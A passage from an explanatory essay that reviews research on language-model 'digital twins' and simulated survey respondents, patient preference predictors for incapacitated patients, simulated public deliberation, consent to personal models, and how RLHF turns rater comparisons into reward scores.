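| Twin with interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Predictions based on demographic facts were barely more accurate than assuming everyone gave the most common answer, while the interview added about nine points more. Part of that gain came from the model looking up answers in the interview transcripts. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions, but the transcripts still included the answer to about one in ten of the rest. For about four in ten, the transcripts contained relevant information the model could reason from. For example,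 a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

The two-hour interviews improved predictions of what people said about religion and politics, but not of their choices in economic games, where they decided how much money to share or whether to trust a stranger with it. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins with interviews and survey answers were wrong by 0.29 on average, and twins with only demographics by 0.27. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while people's own choices differed by 0.21 when they were retested. Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind, and a fourth holds equity in it.

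*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used questionnaires instead. The researchers asked 2,058 Americans over 500 questions on subjects including personality, reasoning ability and finances, which took each person about two and a half hours. They held back 88 questions, drawn from classic experiments on biased judgement and a study of shopping at different prices, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini predict each person's answers from the rest. On the rating-scale measure, these simulated "twins" scored 72 per cent, while the participants themselves scored 82 per cent when they answered the questions again, giving the twins a relative accuracy of 88 per cent. Random answers scored 59 per cent. If we count from that level instead of zero, the twins covered a little over half the distance to people's own consistency.

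### The Columbia mega-study

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) then tested twins of the same people on new questions. The researchers, mostly based at Columbia University, invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 further studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or the likelihood of applying for a job. The researchers registered the outcomes and the main measures in advance. Each twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with the person's answers to the original 500 questions. The table compares these twins with simpler alternatives.

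| Source of the predicted answer | Accuracy | Mean correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Most of the accuracy came from the model's general knowledge of how people answer. Adding all the personal data raised accuracy by 0.014, and the gap between the full twins and the demographic ones was small enough that it could be due to chance. The correlation improved more, but only to 0.20, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence. If the answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of that size means that the twins of two randomly chosen people would put them in the right order about 56 per cent of the time.

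Correlation can improve even when accuracy does not, because correlation depends only on the differences between people. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both. Full twins might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order, but each answer is still off by one point.

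Changing the model did not help much. The researchers tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro, a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the participants' earlier answers, and Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments. The best result was a correlation of 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its output randomness set to the minimum.

The new answers may have been hard to predict from the old ones. To check, Peng and colleagues trained a standard statistical model separately for each question, using other participants' answers to that question and their full records. Even when trained on 650 people, the model's predictions had a correlation below 0.29 with the actual answers. The twins were given nobody's answers to the new questions, but they did as well as this model did when trained on about 180 people. So the twins used the records reasonably well, but the records contained little information about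 how someone would answer a new question.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also looked for patterns in the twins' errors and identified five, which other studies have since tested on newer models.

The first is flattening, which they call insufficient individuation. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less from person to person than the people's did. The twins' answers were also closer to those of the model with no personal data (average distance 0.175) than to those of the people they represented (0.252). Part of the 0.252 is unavoidable, since people's second answers in Twin-2K-500 differed from their first by about 0.18.

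The twins' answers were also stereotyped. They were closer to the answers of demographics-only twins (0.132) than to those of the model with no personal data. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) measured stereotyping in models given only demographic facts, testing Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. Political views explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but they explained up to 67 per cent in the models' answers. Stereotyping and flattening can therefore occur together, so that people in the same group answer too much alike and the groups differ too much. A company that used the simulated answers to find the group keenest on something would have picked the wrong group in 50 to 72 per cent of cases.

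Accuracy also differed between groups of people, which Peng and colleagues call representation bias. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. If a hospital used twins to consult its staff, the twins would therefore probably predict doctors' answers more accurately than cleaners' answers.

The twins showed ideological bias. Compared with their human counterparts, they were more trusting of other people, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare and more accepting of hiring by algorithm, and they found targeted advertising less intrusive. Someone using twins to find out whether job seekers mind being screened by software would underestimate how many object.

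The last distortion is hyper-rationality: the twins knew more and reasoned better than the people they were imitating. In Twin-2K-500, 98.8 per cent of the twins correctly answered that 54 African countries belong to the United Nations. Participants also considered a flu with a 10 per cent chance of killing them and a vaccine against it with a 5 per cent chance of killing them. About 45 per cent of the people refused the vaccine, but only 4 per cent of the twins did. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, repeated the tests with newer models. Google's Gemma 4 reproduced 5 of 16 classic effects, and DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11.

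Models can seem more accurate than they are when tested on well-known experiments. For example, people tend to keep the default option. The mega-study's twins showed a strong default effect in a well-known experiment but none in a newly designed one, probably because the published result was in the model's training data.

Peng and colleagues suggest that twins may be more promising as well-informed advisers than as copies. But even if a twin makes fewer mistakes than the person it models, these tests don't show that the person would choose the twin's answers if better informed. The twins were also more favourable to doctors and to technology, and a person who learned more about either might not become more favourable.

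Better data and models have reduced some of the distortions. Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, simulated French, German and Spanish participants in a survey of people over 50. Simulations based only on demographic facts clustered around the average and gave too few wrong or "don't know" answers about finance. Adding about 175 of each person's other answers reduced both problems but did not eliminate them.

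In their revised analysis, Park and colleagues measured eight distortions, which overlap with the Columbia list. Using interviews and survey answers together, rather than demographics alone, closed a median of 53.5 per cent of the gap between simulated and real data. The spread of answers rose from 70 to 87 per cent of the human spread. Twins built from interviews and survey answers matched the person they simulated 73 per cent of the time and a generic simulation 64 per cent, the reverse of the mega-study's result. Hyper-rationality in the economic games did not improve.

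### Why the studies disagree

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain most of the conflict by comparing the twins with a simple baseline. For each question, the baseline predicts that everyone will give the average of the other participants' answers, much like the model in Ines and her colleagues' table. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the Twin-2K-500 evaluation, the baseline reached 92.6 per cent of retest accuracy and the twins 89.0 per cent. The baseline also beat the language models in the mega-study, an American election survey and a collection of 210 social science experiments. A high relative accuracy can therefore come entirely from predicting how people in general answer. The mega-study's correlation across people was low because it does not measure this.

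The comparison is slightly biased against the twins, because the method they are compared with requires real people's answers to the same question, which twins don't need. When nobody has run the survey, a language model's estimate of the average has some value.

To find out what the twins were missing, Ahn and colleagues used the questions that Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice. They split each answer into four parts:

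answer = average for the question + the person's general tendency + her particular response to this question + noise

People's answers differ from the average for three reasons. The first is a general tendency, such as Ines rating most things a little higher than other people do. The second is a particular response, such as her disliking night shifts more than her other answers would suggest. The third is noise, which is whatever changes from one occasion to the next. The table shows how much each part contributes to the differences and how much of each the twins recovered.

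| Part | Share of variance | Recovered by the twins |
|---|---|---|
| General tendency | 6.4% | About a third |
| Particular response | 54.8% | About a tenth |
| Noise | 38.8% | Not predictable |

So most of what the twins missed was stable facts about the person rather than noise. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 per cent of the particular response. Separating stable facts from noise also allows a fairer test of flattening, because a perfect twin would leave out the noise and its answers would have about 78 per cent of the human spread (the square root of 0.612). The median spread for the Twin-2K-500 twins was 58 per cent of the human spread, which is still too narrow.

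In the mega-study, fine-tuning on human answers made the twins' answers more varied, but they matched individual people less well. Their spread rose from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread, while the share of variance they recovered from particular responses fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points.

The twins did much better when the record covered topics similar to those in the questions. They recovered 13.4 percentage points of variance from particular responses on ten questions about government policy, compared with 0.4 points on 29 other questions. This may also explain why Park and colleagues' twins did well, since the interviews and the survey both asked about people's work, beliefs and families. Ahn and colleagues did not test those twins, but they beat the most common answer by up to 13.5 points, so they must have used information about the individual. The agents in Ellis and Huang's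 lottery experiment had a similar advantage, because they had data on the same people's choices between other lotteries.

### Tests of groups and distributions

Predicting a group is easier than predicting its members. Chen and colleagues compared their four models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the American survey, the table was right 58.9 per cent of the time and no model beat it. On the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries, the table scored 38.8 per cent and the best model 27.7 per cent. But the models' distributions for the American survey were very close to the real ones when the researchers asked for the percentage of people who would choose each option. They were much less close when the researchers asked for one answer per simulated person and added up the results.

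*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports similar success with groups. Its system, which is small enough to run on a laptop, correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5 scored 82.9 per cent, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 80.9 per cent and a statistical model using demographics scored 76.8 per cent. On held-out questions from surveys the system had seen in training, about 4.5 per cent of its simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. Using the national figure for every group gave an error of 5.6 per cent, so simulating each group brought a modest gain.

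How well models predict groups also depends on the kind of answer. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on an unpublished Korean experiment from 2010, in which shoppers responded to 12 promotions for instant noodles. The models are unlikely to have seen the experiment in training. Several, including Qwen2.5-VL-72B, predicted which brand people would choose under each promotion better than the overall brand shares did. None of the models, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the spread in the number of packets people bought. Using the overall human distribution for every promotion was more than twice as close as the best model. Four models predicted that everyone would buy noodles under every promotion. Asking the models to reason before answering made their distributions less realistic.

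Simulating more people does not fix such errors. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several versions of DeepSeek and Qwen3. The match with the real population stopped improving after about 50 to 100 simulated people, because a larger sample averages out only random errors, not systematic ones. Giving the models more facts about each person generally made individual predictions more accurate, but sometimes made the simulated population less realistic. The most informative fifth of the facts carried about half of the predictive information.

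*Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026) provides the most direct test of preferences. It compares real choices between pairs of policies by 1,991 adults in Chile, 843 in France and 434 in Brazil with the choices that versions of Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 made when given descriptions of those people. In Chile, the models agreed with the matched person 51 to 57 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. On a held-out set of the Chilean choices, picking whichever policy was more popular overall was right 68 per cent of the time, while the models were right at most 61 per cent of the time.

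Fuentes-Jofre and Candia also placed people and policies on a map, so that people with similar preferences were close together. The simulated people covered only a small part of the map, with 0.4 to 10.5 per cent of the variance of the real people. Swapping the order of the two policies changed 12 to 31 per cent of the models' choices, and choices that change for this reason are poor evidence of what anybody prefers. In one model, labelling the ends of the political scale as extreme left and extreme right changed 20 to 28 per cent of the choices. The labels made the political divisions look more like those among real people but barely improved agreement with individuals.

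### What simulated answers can be used for

The evidence supports using models for rough estimates of group averages, especially when no survey exists and an error would do little harm. In the mega-study, the twins' average answer to a question differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that surveying about ten real people would give a similar error. That is accurate enough for a first guess, but too imprecise for most decisions that would justify paying for a survey.

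Pilot studies are another reasonable use. A researcher can run a questionnaire on simulated people to find confusing questions, or compare twenty versions of an experiment before choosing one to run on real people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, accept this kind of exploration but set a higher standard for confirming a result. They cite a replication of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects. But depending on the model, the simulations also showed significant effects in up to 83 per cent of cases where people had shown none. Reproducing known effects is therefore weak evidence that a new simulated effect is real.

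For confirmation, Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration, which uses a sample of real people to correct the model. Suppose a hospital group simulates 5,000 employees' ratings of a new rota and gets an average of 5.2. It also asks 200 real employees, who give an average of 4.7, while the model's average prediction for them was 5.1. The model's predictions for those 200 were 0.4 too high on average, so the corrected estimate for the 5,000 is 4.8. If the 200 are representative, the correction removes the model's bias, and the simulated answers can make the estimate more precise than the 200 real answers alone. The gain in precision depends on how closely the model's predictions follow people's answers.

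Experts' intuition is a poor substitute for such checks. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly academics and managers, to predict the results of five experiments for humans and for twins. Their forecasts were within the margin of error for humans in all five experiments, but outside it for twins in three.

The evidence does not support using a twin to make one person's choice. Ahn and colleagues argue that a model used this way must predict how the person differs from the average on the question at hand, which is where the twins they tested were weakest. A company that wanted to answer Ines's job offer for her could hold back some of her real decisions about offers and see how often its model predicted them. It should also check whether the model did better than predicting what most pharmacists do with similar offers. If it did not, the company would have no evidence that eight years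 of her messages had helped the model predict her decision.

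## Speaking for people who cannot be asked

A van knocks Ines off her bicycle. Three weeks later she is still unconscious and on a ventilator. Her doctors expect her to survive if they continue treatment, but she would be paralysed, with perhaps one chance in twenty of thinking and communicating clearly again. She never wrote an advance directive saying what treatment she would want if she could no longer decide. Her sister is sure she would want the ventilator switched off, and her brother is sure she would not. The company still has the model it trained on eight years of her messages, and her sister suggests asking the model what Ines would want.

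The company can't check the model against her past decisions, as it could for job offers, because she has never made one like this.

### Substituted judgement and the preference predictor

In many countries, Ines's family would have to follow the rule of substituted judgement and choose what she would choose if she could. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) splits the rule into the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that this decision is the right one. A model could help only with the factual question. If nobody can answer it, the usual alternative is to do what is best for the patient's welfare.

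Early proposals for an algorithm relied on other people's answers. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) recounts, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler suggested in 2014 that researchers survey many people about hypothetical illnesses and relate their answers to facts such as age, religion and education. A hospital could then enter Ines's details and learn what people like her tend to want. Critics objected that this would decide her treatment using facts she might consider irrelevant.

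*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed using the patient's own words instead. The predictor, called the P4, would be a language model trained further on one person's text so that its output is closer to what she would write. The text could include emails, medical records, questionnaire answers and choices made in specially designed games. The P4 would predict which treatment the patient would want, how she would like others to reach the decision, and how strongly she felt about each. Relatives and doctors would treat its answer as one more piece of evidence.

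The case for building one is mostly that the alternatives are weak. Few people write advance directives, and those who do can't foresee every illness. Some patients have no relatives, and relatives who have to decide are often distressed by the responsibility. A model could also draw on far more of Ines's past than her brother remembers. Even so, *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) reports that no clinic had adopted a predictor of any kind 18 years after the first proposal.

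### How well relatives and models predict

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises 16 studies that put hypothetical scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives or other surrogates. The patients said what treatment they would want, and the surrogates guessed their answers correctly about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and several studies found that doctors did worse than either. A more recent review of dementia studies, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), gives a median agreement of 71 per cent.

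The evidence is mixed on whether talking beforehand helps. Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit overall, and *I Wish I Knew* (2025) reports much the same from later work. But two of the older studies in the dementia review found that relatives guessed better after hearing the patient discuss the subject.

When most patients want the same thing, a coin toss is a weak benchmark for relatives' 68 per cent accuracy. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and relatives considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. The relatives were right in 192 cases, but 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so guessing "yes" every time would have been right more often. Agreement beyond chance was only 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This helps explain why some bioethicists describe relatives as barely better than chance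 while others quote figures of 70 per cent or more.

Shalowitz and colleagues tested a similarly crude rule. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if the chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate is at least 1 per cent, and doesn't want it if the chance is lower. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 per cent. These scenarios were easier than average, which is why both figures exceed 68 per cent. The rule would predict that Ines wants to stay on the ventilator, since her chance is about 5 per cent. It would predict the same for anyone in her condition, so it can't show whether her sister or her brother knows her better.

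In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) built the first working predictor from real people's data. They used survey answers from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used the kind of information found in medical records, and a third used more detail about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners, and accuracy reached 70.6 per cent. Two of the researchers, Starke and Jox, had earlier argued that a P4 was unlikely to work soon. But these models learned from survey answers, not from a person's letters or emails.

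Language models have produced mixed results on related tasks. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, gave GPT-4 some of a patient's choices between two donor kidneys and had it predict another. It was right 75.5 per cent of the time after seeing one earlier choice and 80.0 per cent after seeing five. But the 605 patients were synthetic. A statistical model fitted to real patients generated their choices, which probably made them more regular than real ones. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asked real people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Language models hardly improved when shown examples of a person's choices, while a small neural network fitted to the same 20 or so examples predicted 82 per cent of that person's other decisions. Twenty well-chosen questions, answered while Ines was healthy, might therefore have been more useful than thousands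 of emails, and a simpler model might have made better use of the answers.

None of these studies tested a P4 on its intended task. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they are still working on a prototype. They are encouraged by Park and colleagues' twins, which did well on subjects the interviews had covered. Ines's emails, however, are mostly about rotas, stock shortages and her brother's birthday.

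### Thin records and changed minds

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a P4 fails whatever the record contains. Suppose, adapting her examples, that a month before the accident Ines wrote to a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed and attached to a machine. Her family needs only to read that message. They can also see when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking, details that fine-tuning tends to lose. If she never wrote anything on the subject, the P4 will still produce an answer, in her style if its designers wish, but the content will come from what people in general have written. Her family has no reliable way to tell this answer from one based on her own words.

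The record will most likely be mixed. For years, Ines told her family that switching off life support was a sin, as her church taught. Recently she told a friend that she was no longer sure, but she kept repeating the old view at home to avoid a quarrel. If the archive contains 60 messages expressing the old view and four expressing doubt, a model that matches those frequencies will give a 94 per cent chance that she wants to stay on life support. A model that takes account of the reader, as Hong and Li's email system does, could reproduce both views correctly. Its answer would then depend on whether the question resembled one from her brother or one from her friend, and would not show which of them had heard what she really thought.

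Earp and colleagues suggested training for longer on the most relevant material. Marchegiani replies that anyone who knows which messages are relevant can simply read them. She instead proposes a search tool that would find passages relevant to the decision and quote them with their dates and sources, sorted into those for and against treatment.

Her argument is convincing when a record contains one clear statement, but weaker when it contains many faint clues, such as how Ines described her uncle's last months, what she thought of a colleague's return to work in a wheelchair, and how she weighed risks in her own treatment. No single message settles what she would want. A model might combine them better than a tired relative could, though this needs testing. Search also requires interpretation. Marchegiani's sample output lists an email saying that faith is a big part of the patient's life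 as evidence for continuing treatment, which assumes that her faith favours continuing it. A tool that shows the family quotes from private messages may also reveal secrets unrelated to treatment, such as an affair.

*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have an order refusing resuscitation, partly because of cultural differences and partly because of long-standing mistrust of medicine. A model trained on those orders could mistake a patient's mistrust of her doctors for a wish to have every possible treatment.

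Even a full and honest record ends at some point, and people's wishes can change afterwards. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies that asked seriously ill patients more than once about their care. In ten of them, at least half the patients changed their answers. Among the better studies, each additional round of questions was associated with about seven percentage points more patients changing, so studies that ask only twice probably miss many changes. The review counts any change, even one the patient later reversed, and other reviews have found most patients to be stable. But changes often accompanied a shift in health or mood, and Ines's health has changed drastically. The model has no messages from Ines as a patient, so it can at best predict what healthy Ines would say about this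 situation.

Earp and colleagues answer that the same problem affects relatives, who also rely on memories of a healthy person, and advance directives written years ago. This is a good defence of using a P4 alongside relatives, but it gives no reason to prefer the P4 when the two disagree.

### A correct prediction and an authorised decision

Suppose the model is right that Ines would have refused the ventilator. The bioethicist Marco Annoni argues in *It is not about autonomy* (2024) that acting on the prediction would still not respect her autonomy, because she has not decided anything. If a correct guess were enough, he reasons, a doctor could secretly give a placebo to an awake, competent patient after correctly guessing that she would approve, but almost everyone thinks this would wrong the patient.

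Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, reply that the placebo wrongs the patient because the doctor could have asked her. Ines's case is different because nobody can ask her. They regard respect for autonomy as a matter of degree, with a competent patient's own decision at the top, then an advance directive, then a choice based on her known values, and last a stranger's view of what is good for her. They also point out that, by Annoni's standard, ordinary practices such as emergency treatment of unconscious patients would be wrong.

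This answers the placebo example, but the two cases still differ. When Ines signs a refusal, the doctors must stop because she has told them to. When a model gives an 80 per cent chance that she would sign, somebody else has to decide whether that is enough, and is responsible for the decision. The same is true when her sister guesses. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, concludes that anyone who thinks autonomy means making the decision oneself should think that neither a relative's guess nor a machine's preserves it, while anyone who thinks it means living in line with one's own values can accept help from either.

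Annoni does not oppose predictors. He thinks using them could honour what was distinctive about a patient and ease the burden on relatives, which are good aims even if they are different from respecting autonomy.

Patients may also care who decides, and some would want their family to choose even if the family chose wrongly. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8 per cent of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning how often relatives misjudge patients' wishes. Relatives see it differently. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made such decisions supported the idea of a predictor, but many of them thought that they, not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision was made. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient.

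Ballantyne and Style, two critics of the P4, propose using it to draft an advance directive while the person is still well. Ines could have read the draft, crossed out whatever was wrong and signed the rest. Her signature would have given the model's predictions the authority of her own decisions, and her corrections would have shown how far to trust the model on questions the form did not cover.

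### Simulating a public that deliberates

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, suggested a similar approach for whole societies in *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023). Language models could learn from records of people deliberating and then simulate how the public would decide new questions. He expected AI systems to face many such questions, from whether to refuse a racist joke to which drugs are safe enough to approve, and a society cannot call an assembly for each one.

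Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether hospitals may consult a P4 when the patient never agreed to it. The ministry has transcripts from 40 citizens' assemblies on other medical questions. In each, 50 people heard from experts, argued for a weekend and voted.

The model depends entirely on these transcripts. If people with night shifts or small children could not attend, or the organisers chose experts from one side, the model will learn from a distorted picture of public opinion. The transcripts also contain almost nothing about quiet members, who may have changed their minds without saying so.

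Developers then train a model to predict what each participant says next, given that person's background and the discussion so far. As with Ines's emails, the model can reach a lower loss without getting better at predicting what matters, in this case when an argument changes somebody's vote. The model may also understate the differences between participants, as the Columbia twins did, and a simulated assembly whose members are too alike will agree too easily.

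Next, the ministry gives the model the new question and runs the discussion hundreds of times with different simulated members. Each speech becomes part of the input for the next one, so a fact invented in the first hour can mislead every later speaker. The new question may also depend on facts that none of the 40 assemblies discussed, such as how accurate a P4 is.

Before turning simulated votes into policy, the ministry could test the model by training it on 30 assemblies and predicting the other ten. It should compare the model's accuracy with that of a poll taken before the discussions began. If seven of the ten assemblies ended with the majority they started with, copying the opening poll would predict 70 per cent of the outcomes correctly without any knowledge of deliberation. Even a model that beats the poll only forecasts votes that nobody cast, so people on the losing side have had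 no chance to argue their case, as they would in a real assembly. A ministry could reasonably use simulations to decide which questions to put to a real assembly, or to find arguments that its staff had missed.

### What Ines would want if she knew more

Leike described his proposal as a step towards coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as a goal for a very powerful AI. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes it roughly as doing what people would want if they knew what the AI knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves better, to the extent that most of them would then agree. Applied to one person, this is a demanding version of informed preference.

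Ines's messages reflect what she believed when she wrote them. Suppose she once wrote, "Never put me on a ventilator, nobody comes off those things." Many patients do come off them. An accurate imitator will repeat the refusal, because that is what she would have said. To predict her informed view, a model would have to identify the false belief she gave as her reason, correct it, and predict what she would then say. She might accept the ventilator, or she might still refuse it if the remark about survival was only a polite way of saying that she dreaded dependence.

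The last of these steps is the hardest to learn from records. Many people who are well informed about ventilators are intensive-care nurses or former patients, whose views differ from Ines's for reasons other than knowledge, so a model needs evidence of how the same people's answers change when they learn the facts. To collect it, researchers could ask people about a treatment, give a random half of them accurate information, and ask again. Murali and colleagues found a hint that knowledge affects how preferences change. In three of the four relevant studies, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to change their preferences, or changed them in a different direction. Those studies did not vary what patients knew, so something else, such as worsening health, could explain both the misunderstanding and the change in preferences.

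Experiments like this would test whether a model can predict the effect of one fact on people who can answer. They could not test a prediction of what Ines would want with all the relevant facts and enough time, because nobody has been in that position. The order in which she learned the facts might affect her conclusion, and then there would be no single informed view to predict. Some facts may also be impossible to learn from a description, such as what her life would be like after two years of paralysis. If she recovered and approved of the decision, that would be some evidence, but as Earp and colleagues point out, illness can change people so much that her approval would not show what she would have said before the accident.

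The P4's designers say it should predict what fits a patient's deeper values, which is not necessarily what she would choose. If a patient once refused an injection only because she was terrified of needles, they would not want the model to refuse injections for her. Yet the standard test compares predictions with the answers people give to hypothetical scenarios. A model that correctly disregarded the fear would score lower whenever the patient's own answer reflected it. High accuracy on this test is therefore evidence that a model predicts stated preferences, but only indirect evidence that it predicts the deeper ones.

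Asking a language model to write as a wiser Ines does not avoid the difficulty. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Alignment: "Do what I would have wanted you to do"* points out that any blueprint for a fusion power plant on today's internet must be fictional or wrong, since nobody knows how to build one. A model that only predicts text should therefore produce a convincing fake. Similarly, no genuine text by a fully informed Ines exists. A model may still reason well about what she would think, and its reasoning may help her family, but they would have to judge that reasoning on its merits because they could not check the conclusion against anything she wrote.

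### Consent to being modelled

Ines agreed to let a company model her to predict her answers about jobs, but she did not agree to the model's use in intensive care. Earp and colleagues think that people should ideally decide in advance whether they want a P4, which data it may use and how much weight it should have against their relatives' views. For patients who never did so, they list four options without choosing between them: ask the relatives for permission, use only public information, go ahead without permission, or do without a P4. A model that runs on the hospital's own computers would keep her emails from outside companies, but half the messages in her archive are from other people, who have not agreed to their use.

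Doctors consult the model for Ines's sake, but other people could use such a model for their own purposes. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022) consider this possibility in *Mimetic Models*. They define a mimetic model as one trained on a specific person's data to simulate that person in new situations. (The term is unrelated to Kim and colleagues' "mimetic alignment", which copies people in general.) They distinguish the target, whom the model simulates, from its creator, its operator and whoever interacts with it. Ines is both target and operator when she has her model answer her email, but only the target when a rival candidate buys a copy.

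Deception is the obvious danger, but they argue that openly labelled models raise problems too. Someone preparing to negotiate with Ines could rehearse against her model repeatedly to find out which arguments she gives in to. Chess players already study their opponents' past games, and a model trained on those games makes this preparation easier and possibly more effective. A university could replace a popular teaching assistant with a simulation of her, which raises the question of what it owes her for the simulation's work. If the simulation is rude to students, her reputation may suffer, even if it is copying her accurately.

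Making the copy less accurate can also mislead people. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ask whether it is deceptive to use a model of yourself that is secretly more polite than you are. Ines might welcome the extra politeness in her email. But if her family consulted the model with the same setting on while she was in intensive care, they would read a softened version of her views on ventilators.

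## Recorded human judgements as a training signal

Before her accident, Ines earned extra money by reading pairs of chatbot answers to questions about medicines and clicking on the one she thought was better. The developer pooled her clicks with those of other raters and used them for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The first step of RLHF is imitation, because the reward model learns to predict which answer a rater would pick. Unlike in the earlier cases, the model copies people's judgements of answers instead of answers they wrote.

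### Turning comparisons into scores

Suppose a user writes, "I've got a cold. Which antibiotic should I ask for?" One answer explains that colds come from viruses, which antibiotics don't kill. The other recommends amoxicillin. Seven raters out of ten pick the first. Developers usually turn such choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

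Here r is the score the reward model gives an answer. If the model gives the correction 1.50 and the amoxicillin answer 0.65, the gap is 0.85, and the formula predicts that a rater will pick the correction 70 per cent of the time. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 101.50 and 100.65 would give the same result.

Developers train the reward model with the same cross-entropy loss as the model of Ines's job offers, so its loss is lowest when it matches the raters' 70 per cent. A reward model that gave the correction 99 per cent because the correction is true would have a higher loss. Training therefore rewards knowledge of pharmacology only to the extent that the raters have it.

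The formula also has the same form as the economists' rule for inferring values from choices, and the same weakness. It treats a seven-to-three split as a moderate difference in quality, even though the split might come from seven raters who know about viruses and three who don't. Lambert's broader objection, in *Lecture 8* of an online course on RLHF, is that the theorem that would justify representing someone's preferences by a single number assumes those preferences are consistent, but raters' preferences drift and depend on how the question is framed. The number also mixes accuracy with tone, length, taste and the design of the rating screen.

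### Optimising a chatbot against the score

Next, the developer adjusts the chatbot's policy π to maximise this quantity:

average of r(y) over the chatbot's answers y − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

The second term penalises the chatbot for moving away from π_ref, the model as it was before this stage, and β sets how large the penalty is. The best policy multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(r(y)/β) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If the chatbot gave the two answers about colds equally often before this stage, their new probabilities depend on β as follows.

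| β | Correction | Amoxicillin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 15% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.02% |

With β at 1, the chatbot reproduces the raters' split. With smaller values it exaggerates the majority view, which suppresses errors that a minority of raters make but amplifies errors that most of them share. Here, the raters were wrong three times in ten, so the chatbot will almost never recommend amoxicillin. But if seven raters in ten share a user's misconception on another question, 97 per cent of the chatbot's answers will repeat it when β is 0.25.

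### The proof that RLHF is a kind of imitation

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, prove that the second step can also count as imitation. They use the scores to define a policy, which multiplies each answer's probability under π_ref by e^(r(y)) and rescales. They then train this policy by behavioural cloning on the answers that raters chose. Leaving out a term that the scores don't affect, the loss for each chosen answer is:

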